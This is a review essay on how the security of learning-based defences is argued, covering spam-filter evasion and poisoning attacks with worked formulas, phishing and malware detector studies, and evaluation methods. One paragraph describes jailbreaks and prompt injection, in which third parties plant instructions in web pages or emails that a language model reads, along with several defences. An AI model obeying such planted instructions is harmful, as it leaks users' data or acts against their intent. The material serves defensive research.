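# Informal analysis, systematic evaluation and formal threat models in the security of learning-based techniques

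## Learning-based security techniques and how their security is argued

A learning-based security technique is a protective measure whose security claim depends on the behaviour of a trained model, a program that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Examples include spam filters, many detectors of malware and network intrusions, and some of the guards that developers use to keep hostile text from steering language models. Anyone who proposes such a technique needs to explain why it will withstand people who want it to fail. Very often that explanation is an informal analysis, meaning a security argument made in prose, without a fixed attacker model, and supported by a few chosen experiments. Researchers disagree about whether this is adequate, which matters in practice because somebody has to decide what evidence to ask for before a filter or guard is deployed.

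Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*, attribute the interest in learning to the complexity of modern systems, which fixed, hand-designed mechanisms handle less and less well. They also caution that adversaries change their behaviour in response to the learning.

### Why attackers upset ordinary machine learning

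Most learning methods assume that training examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will meet later. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption. A great deal hangs on it. The designers of a spam filter want a rule *h* with a low expected loss over all the mail it will ever process:

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

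Here *x* is a message, *y* its true label, *ℓ* the penalty for a wrong answer and *D* the probability distribution that produces the mail. Because *D* is unknown, the learning algorithm minimises the average penalty on examples already collected, and the designers trust that average because they expect future mail to come from *D* too. A spammer who reads about the filter and rewrites their messages has changed *D*. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, trace most attacks to such a mismatch between the training data and later inputs, which an adversary creates by altering either one.

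They also point out that the usual guarantees of learning theory cover only average performance over *D*. A model can score close to 100% on test data and still be wrong about most of the inputs that *D* rarely produces. Those inputs stay rare unless an attacker makes them on purpose, and an attacker can make as many as they like.

### A spam filter and its attackers

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from two piles of one user's mail, spam and legitimate, with about 4,000 messages in each pile in his case. For every word, a program compares how often the word turns up in the two piles. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, a follow-up essay, works through the word "cash": if it occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and in 3 of 500 legitimate messages, its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or about 0.97. When a new message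 arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If *P* is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Innocent words count as much as guilty ones. Suppose seven of the fifteen words have a probability of 0.99 and the other eight have 0.01. Seven of the innocent words cancel out the seven guilty ones, and the remaining innocent word brings *P* to 0.01.

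The filter can let a spam through (a false negative) or block a legitimate message (a false positive). Graham thought that for most users missing a legitimate message was about ten times worse than receiving a spam, and he doubled the word counts from legitimate mail to make the filter more likely to let messages through.

A security goal is a requirement whose violation compromises something worth protecting. Barreno and colleagues name two, and each type of error tends to violate a different one. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching what the system protects, and false negatives violate it. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false positives tend to violate it because the filter itself then rejects legitimate mail.

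A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The obvious attacker of a spam filter wants to reach inboxes, but an unscrupulous merchant might want the filter to block a competitor's traffic. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and in many cases something about the training data. They would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate them, which is common practice in security research. The threat model should also state the limits of the attacker's capabilities, since an attacker who can add mail to the training data may not control its labels, for instance when people label it by hand. Papernot and colleagues hold that the security of any system is measured against its threat model, so the claim "this filter is secure" has no definite meaning without one.

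Spammers can attack such a filter by evasion or poisoning. Evasion changes the input to an already trained model, as when a spammer rewords a message. Poisoning changes the data from which the model learns. Graham's filter is open to both because it keeps learning from the messages the user deletes as spam, and spammers have some influence over those messages. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction in its current terminology, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment.

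### Three axes for sorting attacks

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes, and their illustrations all concern a spam filter.

The first is influence, which is whether the attacker affects training. They call attacks that do causative and attacks that don't exploratory. In their example of a causative attack, a spammer sends harmless-looking messages built from the vocabulary of a planned campaign. The filter retrains on them, learns to treat that vocabulary as innocent, and misses the campaign when it arrives. "Exploratory" is a slightly broader term than "evasion" because it also covers probing a filter to learn how it behaves.

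The axis of security violation separates integrity from availability. A spam message that reaches the inbox is an integrity violation. In the paper's hypothetical example of an availability violation, an attacker sends messages that mix spam with ordinary words, so that after retraining the filter associates those words with spam and starts to block normal mail. The same group also carried out this attack on SpamBayes, a widely used filter.

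Specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. The attacker in the last example might want to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, or as much legitimate mail as possible. Barreno and colleagues regard this axis in particular as a spectrum.

The axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack, but attacks are spread unevenly across them. Few attacks target availability without influencing training. In the spam example, the attacker sends a campaign under the victim's address so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox, which hardly involves the learned model. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training usually has easier ways to do it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses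 a model's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. They also reported that most known attacks on deployed spam filters were exploratory attacks on integrity, in which spammers disguise suspicious content or add innocent content, but they found causative attacks more compelling to study. The taxonomy does not settle how much weight an analyst should give to attacks that few people have yet tried.

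### Detectors and defences of models

Some proposals use a model to detect attacks on something else, as a spam filter does for an inbox, a malware classifier for a computer, and an intrusion detector for a network. Other proposals protect the model itself. One long-studied threat to models is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it.

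Language models have brought further threats, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to act against its designer's intent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's intent. Jailbreaks mostly aim to produce harmful content, while prompt injections aim to harm particular people by leaking data, altering files or sending unauthorised messages. One defence, Spotlighting, marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Other defences, including Circuit Breakers and StruQ, train the model on examples of attacks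 in the hope that it will resist new ones.

The same question applies to both detectors and defences, but the attacker's limits seem to differ. Malware must still work after its author disguises it. Spam must still sell, and Barreno and colleagues note that heavy disguise may make a message worth less to the spammer. For images, researchers commonly limit the size of the alteration, which they can measure. It is much harder to say what limit applies to someone who writes hostile text for a language model, since they can use almost any wording that works.

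### Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and access

The easiest way to test either kind of technique is with a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks chosen without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence. Barreno and colleagues recount an old example from intrusion detection. A detector called stide watched the sequence of requests that a program made to the operating system, through a window of fixed length, and raised an alarm at any sequence that did not occur in normal use. Researchers rewrote known exploits so that the shortest sequence not found in normal use was longer than the window. The rewritten exploits did the same damage, and the detector missed them. Testing with only the original exploits would not have revealed this weakness.

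Nasr and colleagues say that researchers now commonly test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by reusing fixed sets of attacks. These attacks worked against some earlier model when they were published. Nasr and colleagues find that researchers who do run an automated search for new attacks typically use a generic method with a small computing budget, without adapting it to the defence.

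The usual measure in all such tests is the attack success rate, which is hard to interpret unless the denominator is stated. Suppose an attacker sends a hundred variants of a message to each of ten inboxes, and one variant gets through to each. The success rate is 1% if one counts attempts and 100% if one counts inboxes. Reporting only the 1% would make the inboxes seem safer than they are.

Testers also have to say how much of the model the attacker can inspect. A white-box attacker knows all the model's parameters and can calculate how each small change to an input changes the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. NIST adds a grey-box range between white-box and black-box access, which includes, for example, an attacker who knows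 the model's design but not its parameters. According to NIST, black-box attacks are more practical, and the main reason to study white-box attacks is to see how a system performs in the worst case.

A threat model should also include the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker plenty of it because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence an attacker can break with a day's work on rented hardware is not secure in any strong sense. Someone who defends a spam filter may see this differently, because the filter has done its job if each message costs more to disguise than it earns.

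### An informal analysis, written out

The following passage is invented, figures included. It is the sort of thing that a developer might publish alongside a new spam filter.

> The filter learns from each user's own mail, so a spammer cannot know which words it treats as innocent. Misspelling a suspicious word does not help for long, because the misspelling soon becomes a sign of spam too. To get through, a spammer would have to write messages that resemble the user's ordinary correspondence, which sell very little. In a trial on two months of mail from four colleagues, the filter caught 99.2% of the spam and blocked one legitimate message. The developers also reworded twenty of the caught spams by hand, and the filter still caught eighteen. It is therefore robust against evasion.

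This argument is reasonable and informative, but the developers never specify who the attacker is. Their remark about selling suggests a bulk advertiser. A fraudster who wants to send one false invoice to one accountant needs no sales pitch, and can first learn something about the accountant's correspondence. The developers also make a claim about the attacker's knowledge, that spammers "cannot know" the innocent words, without testing it. They don't estimate how many variants a spammer could feasibly try or how many sales a vaguer message would lose. Nor do they discuss poisoning, although the filter retrains on incoming mail.

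The developers' word "robust" sets no threshold, so no result could contradict it. Two of the twenty reworded spams (10%) got through, and they counted this as a success without saying how many would have been a failure. A more specific claim, also invented, is that a spammer who knows the algorithm, has seen none of the user's mail and may add up to a hundred words to each message will get at most 5% of blocked spam through. This claim contains no more mathematics than the original, but an afternoon's experiment could refute it.

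The invented passage is close to a real argument by Graham, who wrote that statistical filters are "hard to trick". He reasoned that a spammer could only use fewer bad words or more innocent ones. The innocent words that count are the names of a user's friends and the terms of their work, which differ from person to person, so he concluded that spammers had no way to find them. He tested his filter on his own mail, where about one spam a week got through out of some 45 a day. He also gave figures for cost, which most such arguments lack. One spammer charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, and if filters cut the response a hundredfold, that mailing would be worth $220.

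In the earlier essay, Graham had also insisted that anyone with a plan for filtering spam must say how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how it worked. This question concerns an adaptive attacker, and he answered it by argument alone. He printed a spam that had got past his filter because it happened to be full of the names of programming languages and of a friend. He took some comfort from it, since the same message would probably have failed against anybody else's filter. But one could as easily read it as showing what an attacker who knew a little about him could do deliberately.

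Lowd and Meek, of the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, tested the doubtful step. They added words typical of legitimate mail to spam that two kinds of statistical filter were blocking. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get 50% of that spam past either one. This does not fully refute Graham's argument, because he recommended filters trained on a single person's mail, which might do better. But it shows that the premise could be tested by experiment and that it held up poorly for these two filters.

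### Three positions

Defenders of informal analysis hold that a careful prose argument, supported by a few well-chosen experiments, can justify adopting a technique. Advocates of systematic evaluation want techniques tested by a stated procedure that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability and searches for the strongest attack within those limits. Advocates of formal threat models want the attacker defined mathematically, so that a claim about every attacker the model covers can be proved or refuted.

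Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, give a compact instance of the formal approach: they specify the learner and the attacker's constraints, compute the best attack under those constraints, and derive an upper bound on the harm. Certified robustness is another, a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input change within a stated set. (Barreno and colleagues write the contest as a game between attacker and defender, which is formal in a looser way.)

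Researchers can combine these approaches. Laskov and Kloft, for example, ran experiments to check how tight their bounds were. Every systematic test or proof also starts from an informal argument that the attacker it considers is the one to worry about.

Many authors rely on informal analysis, but few defend it as a principle. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that learning-based security work in general is prone to subtle pitfalls that can leave a system unfit for its task. Carelessness may explain some of the reliance on informal analysis, but better methods are also scarce. According to NIST, the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the strongest kind found in cryptography, and developers adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice. In 2013, Joseph and colleagues found only limited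 research on provably robust learning. Ten years later, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Security of Machine Learning (Dagstuhl Seminar 22281)* that the field still had no comprehensive theory or design methodology. A developer who wants to go beyond informal analysis therefore has to choose a method as well as apply it.

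## The case for informal analysis with selected experiments

The best case for informal analysis rests on four arguments, drawn from what researchers and practitioners have said for other purposes. First, early ideas need tests that are quick and easy to run. Second, real attackers mostly use methods that take little effort. Third, a trained model is usually one layer of defence among several, and its owners can retrain it when it fails. Fourth, for many tasks nobody can yet state formally what the technique should protect.

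### Cheap tests for early ideas

Somebody with a new idea for a spam filter first needs to know whether it works. It may block too much legitimate mail or run too slowly, and a small experiment can show this in an afternoon. Searching for the strongest attack takes far longer, and the effort is wasted if the filter was no good. Reviewers who demand that search at the outset will also discourage some people, a few of whom would have had useful ideas.

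The argument depends on the assumptions that rigorous testing takes much more effort than a first experiment, that most bad ideas fail the first experiment, and that people abandon good ideas when too much effort is required at the start. The first assumption is plausible. Nobody knows how many good ideas people abandon, since those ideas leave no record.

Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate, and a strict reviewer might require robustness too early. In *Ares*, a paper on a framework for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) trained the same image classifier in two ways. With ordinary training, it labelled 93% of unaltered images correctly but only 2% of attacked ones. Training on adversarial examples raised its accuracy on attacked images to 52% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 83%. They report that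 practitioners are unwilling to make this trade.

All this justifies running a small experiment, but a small experiment supports only a modest claim. Graham's trial on his own mail couldn't show that his filter was hard to trick, because nobody in the trial was trying to trick it. Testing can also expand as the claim does. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) single out the designers of FlowLens, a system that recognises websites from network traffic, who first tested it against attackers who did not know it existed and then gave the attackers more knowledge and capability. Once somebody wants to use a filter on other people's mail, it is no longer an early idea, and the argument for saving effort no longer applies.

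### How real attackers behave

In much research on attacks, a white-box attacker uses the model's gradient to choose which small changes to make. If real attackers never do this, resistance to optimised attacks may be the wrong thing to measure, and a defender would learn more from a few experiments with the tricks they do use.

The best evidence for this comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from universities, Meta and two security companies. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company what attacks its phishing detector faced. The detector compares screenshots of web pages with the appearance of well-known brands and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 uncertain cases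 among pages imitating the 40 most targeted domains. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples.

None of the 100 pages appeared to have been made using gradient calculations. The phishers restyled the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped something in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Some of these tricks against software that reads text in images are decades old. The authors acknowledge that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page without asking the attacker.

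A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. Analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The study is therefore a poor guide to attacks that a detector misses entirely, although it is a good guide to those that the detector flags as uncertain.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied more determined attackers, the entrants in a 2021 contest. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They could see each detector's estimate of the probability that a page was phishing, but not how the detector worked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 608 was one person, who finished in twelve days. The winning pair waited until the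 final day to submit their last entry, so that they could see how few queries they had to beat. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a misleading measure of what an attack requires, because they leave out time and expertise.

The contest supports the view that attackers can do without gradients, since the top three teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. But it gives little support to informal analysis, because these teams targeted particular detectors and used the detectors' answers as feedback. Their attacks were therefore adaptive, even though some needed few queries. A developer who had tried a few favourite tricks by hand would have had little idea which attacks to expect.

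Even the phishers in the July sample were adapting. Blurring a bank's logo does nothing to persuade a victim and makes sense only as a response to software that detects logos. Attackers' current methods depend on which easy ones still work. In a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why defenders should give priority to adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detectors. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it also implies that once defenders deal with the common attacks, the next easiest kind becomes worth using.

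Most of this evidence dates from 2021 and 2022 and concerns phishing and spam. A more recent study of a working malware detector, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), recommends judging defences by how much harder they make attacks in practice, which is close in spirit to this argument. It also urges researchers to find real systems and develop attacks that cause a specific harm, which takes more than a few chosen experiments. Neither work settles how people attack language models through planted text, where trying a new wording takes almost no effort.

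### What Apruzzese and colleagues ask for

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* criticises research on attacks against machine learning and defences against them, based on a review of all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% ran their experiments on images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only a fifth experimented on a real system, and 27% didn't mention costs. The papers also used "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so that one paper's grey-box attacker knew as much as another's white-box attacker.

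But they want more precise threat models, which define what the attacker knows and can do for every component of a system, including the steps before and after the model. They also want estimates of the costs to both attacker and defender, including human effort. A designer would compare what an attack would earn with what it would cost to judge how likely it is, then simulate it to see how much damage it does, and build a countermeasure only if the risk justifies the expense. Their two remaining positions are that industry and academia should collaborate and that researchers should be able to publish their code without fear of blame for honest mistakes.

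They also say that researchers may appropriately study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to rejecting a paper merely because it studies an attacker who knows less, when that attacker is the likely one. They accepted a warning from a reviewer of their paper not to confuse a defence that holds up when attackers can only send queries with one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Many informal analyses, including the claim that spammers "cannot know" a user's innocent words, rely on the attacker's ignorance.

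### What practitioners worry about

Surveys show that attacks on models are a low priority for the people who build learning-based systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked adequate tools to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17%) had seen somebody circumvent an AI system at work, but only five described an attack on the learning itself, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. The other reports described incidents such as data breaches and stolen computing time, or were too vague to classify.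 About half of all participants thought an attack on their systems was unlikely in the next year.

These numbers fit the argument from attackers' behaviour, but they only cover what people noticed, and successful evasion of a detector is hard to notice. Low concern can also come from misunderstanding. When Grosse and colleagues asked why evasion was irrelevant, eleven answers were that attackers had no access to the necessary data, which is a valid reason. Five others were that the training data was of good quality, but evasion does not involve changing the training data. Participants who knew more about machine learning security were also more concerned about individual attacks.

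Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, similarly report that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This result adds little evidence because they surveyed only twelve people, recruited some of them at a cybersecurity conference, and ran six statistical tests on the answers.

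A larger survey gives the argument better support. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders can access in their systems. They found that research often assumes too powerful an attacker, such as one who can alter a large share of the training data or send a very large number of queries. Yet for each of the six kinds of attack they examined, some real systems met the basic requirements, and some attacks need few resources. The survey therefore gives developers good reason to assume a weaker attacker than the research literature does, but they still have to specify what that attacker can do.

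### Layers and retraining

Facebook's defence against spam, another case study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, shows why a weak model may not matter much. Before a post reaches the models that judge its content, Facebook checks for signs of automation, then whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and then whether its activity resembles that of normal users. A spammer has to pass every check. A spammer whose post is blocked can't tell which check caught it, and an identical post may get a different response another time. Spammers who post rarely and imitate ordinary users can slip past the activity check, but the authors find this acceptable because one spam post earns so little that few people would bother.

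A developer of such a system might reasonably settle for a rough analysis of any single model in it. This reasoning assumes that the layers fail independently. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten, one attack in 10,000 gets through all four when the misses are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when the same attacks fool every layer.

Ahmed and colleagues simulated a defence that answers each query with a model picked at random from a pool of up to six. An attacker with full knowledge still generally succeeded, and training the models on adversarial examples only delayed this a little. They attribute the ineffectiveness to the models having such similar gradients that a change that fooled one model tended to fool the rest. This is a harsh test, since the models all did the same job on the same kind of image, whereas Facebook's layers analyse different things.

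A 2020 malware contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, was closer to practice. The winning defence combined a trained model, matching against known malware, and a layer meant to catch attackers who were probing it. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted, but the winning attackers used a simple, well-known kind of disguise to get all 50 of their samples past every detector, including this one.

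Sometimes other parts of the system act on the model's output without checking it, so the model isn't really one layer among several. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that models now sit inside tools that don't look like machine learning from the outside, and that some belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that the security of everything else depends on.

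The case for informal analysis also relies on retraining. In the Twitter discussion, Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if somebody used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher who had worked on such attacks, replied that his group had only wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, not to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two had different attackers in mind, which seems right. An attacker who sends the same thing to a million people gives defenders many examples to learn from, whereas a fraudster who sends one false invoice to one accountant gives them a single example, which they get only after the money is gone.

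Quick repair also requires that someone notices the failure, that the harm is reversible and that the new training data are sound. Retraining does not help a person whose private files have leaked. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues reported that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job.

### Goals that resist formal statement

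The last argument is that mathematics has little to work with when nobody can define the thing to protect. The usual definition of an adversarial example already has this problem. If *M* is the model, *x* an input with true label *y*, and *ε* the attacker's alteration, then

$$M(x) = y, \qquad M(x+\varepsilon) \neq y, \qquad \text{and the true label of } x+\varepsilon \text{ is still } y.$$

A computer can check the conditions on *M*, but people often have to judge whether the true label has stayed the same. An altered phishing page, for example, is still a phishing page if it would still fool the bank's customers, and there is no formula for that. The usual limit on the size of *ε* avoids this problem for images but not for malware, whose author can change a great deal because nobody looks at the bytes.

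Some attacks succeed even though the model makes no mistake. In an experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues recount, researchers made real cars stop for "phantom" human figures with no depth. The cars' developers had tuned them to prioritize human shapes, so the system worked as intended. A proof that the model never mislabels an object would not have ruled out this attack.

This argument succeeds against anyone who wants immediate proofs for everything, but it does not excuse a developer from saying who the attacker is, because a threat model can be precise without being mathematical. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attacker by stating what the attacker knows about each of five elements of the target system and can do to it. They want realistic attackers so that defenders don't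 waste resources on unlikely threats while neglecting more serious ones. The organisers of the 2021 phishing contest also managed without a formal definition of phishing. They required each altered page to keep its appearance and to score below 0.1 on a detector, and anyone could check both.

### When informal analysis would be enough

Informal analysis would be enough for a particular technique if the following claims were true of it. Developers can test all of these claims, and testing most of them takes less work than a full search for the strongest attack.

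1. The developers claim no more than their experiments support. An outsider who reads the claim should be able to name a result that would refute it.
2. The people who attack the technique use methods like the ones in the experiments, and go on doing so after deployment. Logs can show this, as long as analysts also review a random sample of the inputs that the technique confidently let through.
3. Getting past the technique costs more than it earns. Developers could hire a few skilled people, give them the access that a real attacker would have, and count the hours.
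4. Other layers catch what the model misses. To find out, developers need to send the inputs that fool the model through the whole system, since separate miss rates for each layer will not reveal a shared weakness.
5. Defenders notice failures and repair them before the harm becomes serious or permanent. They can plant attacks of their own and time the response.
6. People agree about what counts as a successful attack. If two judges who work separately often disagree over the same cases, then a reported success rate means very little.

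## The case for systematic adversarial evaluation

Developers who tested the six claims above would already be doing more than an informal analysis. Advocates of systematic evaluation go further, holding that a security claim deserves belief only after someone has made an organised search for ways it fails, found none, and published enough detail for others to repeat the search.

Barreno and colleagues treat systematic adversarial evaluation as established practice in computer security. They describe it as a continual process of determining the classes of attack on a system, measuring its resilience to them, and strengthening it. The process repeats because the strengthened system may have new weaknesses.

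### SpamBayes, attacked and repaired

A Berkeley group that included Barreno applied these steps to the spam filter SpamBayes, using their taxonomy of attacks to guide the first step. Spammers at the time mostly disguised messages to get them through, but the taxonomy also included attacks that poison a filter so that it blocks legitimate mail. Testers who only collected spammers' existing tricks would have had no reason to try such an attack.

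*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) sets limits on the attacker. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers. The filter retrains periodically on the mail it receives, and it always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. This last limit favours the defender, because an attacker whose messages were labelled legitimate in training could do more damage.

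Like Graham's filter, SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, so spam full of ordinary words makes those words look like signs of spam. Suppose an inbox has 5,000 messages of each kind, and ignore a small correction that SpamBayes makes for rare words. A word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages that contain it, the word occurs in 101 of 5,101 spams and 5 of 5,000 legitimate messages, and its score rises to 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.001), or 0.95. The score of a word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages rises only to 0.17. The attack therefore does most harm to the less common words, which distinguish one person's mail from another's.

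Nelson and colleagues also worked out which attack would be strongest. Let *a* be the attacker's message, *m* the next legitimate message, *p* the attacker's beliefs about which words *m* will contain, and *I*ₐ(*m*) the spam score that the filter gives *m* after learning from *a*. The attacker wants

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\left[I_a(m)\right].$$

Adding a word to the attack message *a* does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when one of its words becomes more suspicious. So the best attack contains every word that the target message *m* might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would include all possible words, which a dictionary approximates. An attacker who knows the target message needs only the words in it. Nelson and colleagues call these the dictionary attack and the focused attack.

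Graham argued that spammers cannot know which words a user's filter treats as innocent. The dictionary attack doesn't require that knowledge, as long as the words are in the dictionary.

The group tested both attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (1%) built from the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and a defender who looked at message length might notice them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they did not study how attackers and people who inspect the training data might respond to each other.

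The focused attack was tested on 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed half of a target's words and sent 100 messages made the filter misclassify the target 32% of the time. In a larger attack, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

For the third step, the group proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, a program trains one copy of the filter with the message and another without it, then compares the two on labelled messages. If the new message makes the filter substantially worse, the program discards it. In a small first trial, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams.

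Barreno and colleagues later tested it more thoroughly, on inboxes of about 1,000 messages in which the attacker supplied 1% of the training mail. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly. For the focused attack, it counts only the targeted messages.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
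| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all the words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI defeats the dictionary attacks but fails against most focused ones. A focused attack targets a single future message, which may look nothing like the messages RONI uses to measure damage. Even when the attacker guessed every word of that message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages.

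The larger trial also revealed drawbacks that the first had missed. RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary messages and made training roughly a hundred times slower. Without an attack, it lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 97% to 95%, although it also raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. If the group had tested RONI only against the dictionary attack, they could have reported a complete success.

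The study supports systematic evaluation because the group found a serious weakness by working through the possible classes of attack, then found a gap in their own repair the same way. It does not show that anybody was poisoning spam filters like this.

### A general procedure

The Berkeley group focused their study on one filter, but in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) wanted a procedure that the designer of any classifier could follow before deploying it.

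The designer first writes down the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. The designer then specifies what the attacker knows about the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback from the classifier's decisions. The attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data, later inputs or both, how many examples they control, and which features they can change and by how much. Capability also includes the constraints of the application, such as the requirement that altered malware still work.

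Once the designer has settled all this, the attack strategy follows by calculation. Suppose a filter represents a message by numbers *xᵢ*, each 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if not, and adds up weights *wᵢ* for the words present, with a high total meaning spam. A spammer who knows the weights and may change at most *n* words looks for the altered message *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n.$$

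The solution is to apply the *n* changes to the words whose weights matter most. A tester who rewords twenty spams by hand, as in the earlier hypothetical analysis, is guessing at this solution.

The designer then builds the data that the classifier would meet under attack. Within each class *y*, such as spam, a fraction *q* of the examples come from the attacker and the rest from ordinary data:

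$$p(x \mid y) = q\,p_{\text{attack}}(x \mid y) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x \mid y)$$

To simulate evasion by every spammer, the designer sets *q* to 1 for spam in the test data and leaves the training data unchanged. To simulate poisoning, the designer adds the attacker's examples to the training data. Often nobody can write a formula for the attacker's examples, so the designer makes a set of fictitious ones and samples from it. The designer then trains and tests as usual, repeating both steps with stronger and stronger attacks.

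### Curves instead of single scores

The result is a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses two hypothetical classifiers to show why the whole curve matters. The following figures, also invented, give the share of spam that two filters catch when each blocks 1% of legitimate mail and the spammer may change a given number of words in each message.

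| Words changed | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 62% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 74% |
| 40 | 2% | 35% |

An ordinary test covers only the top row, so a designer relying on it would choose filter A. If performance falls steadily between the first two rows, B overtakes A before the spammer has changed two words. Neither filter is much use against a spammer who can change forty words, so the designer also needs to know how many words a spammer can change before the message stops generating sales. The curve shows how much the filters' performance depends on that number but does not provide it.

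Biggio and colleagues found a real case in which an attack changed which of two settings worked better in a network intrusion detector. The settings were for a parameter that controls how closely the detector's model of normal traffic fits individual training examples. Without an attack, the closer fit performed slightly better. When the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data, the looser fit performed better, and its performance hardly fell until the attacker's share passed 30%.

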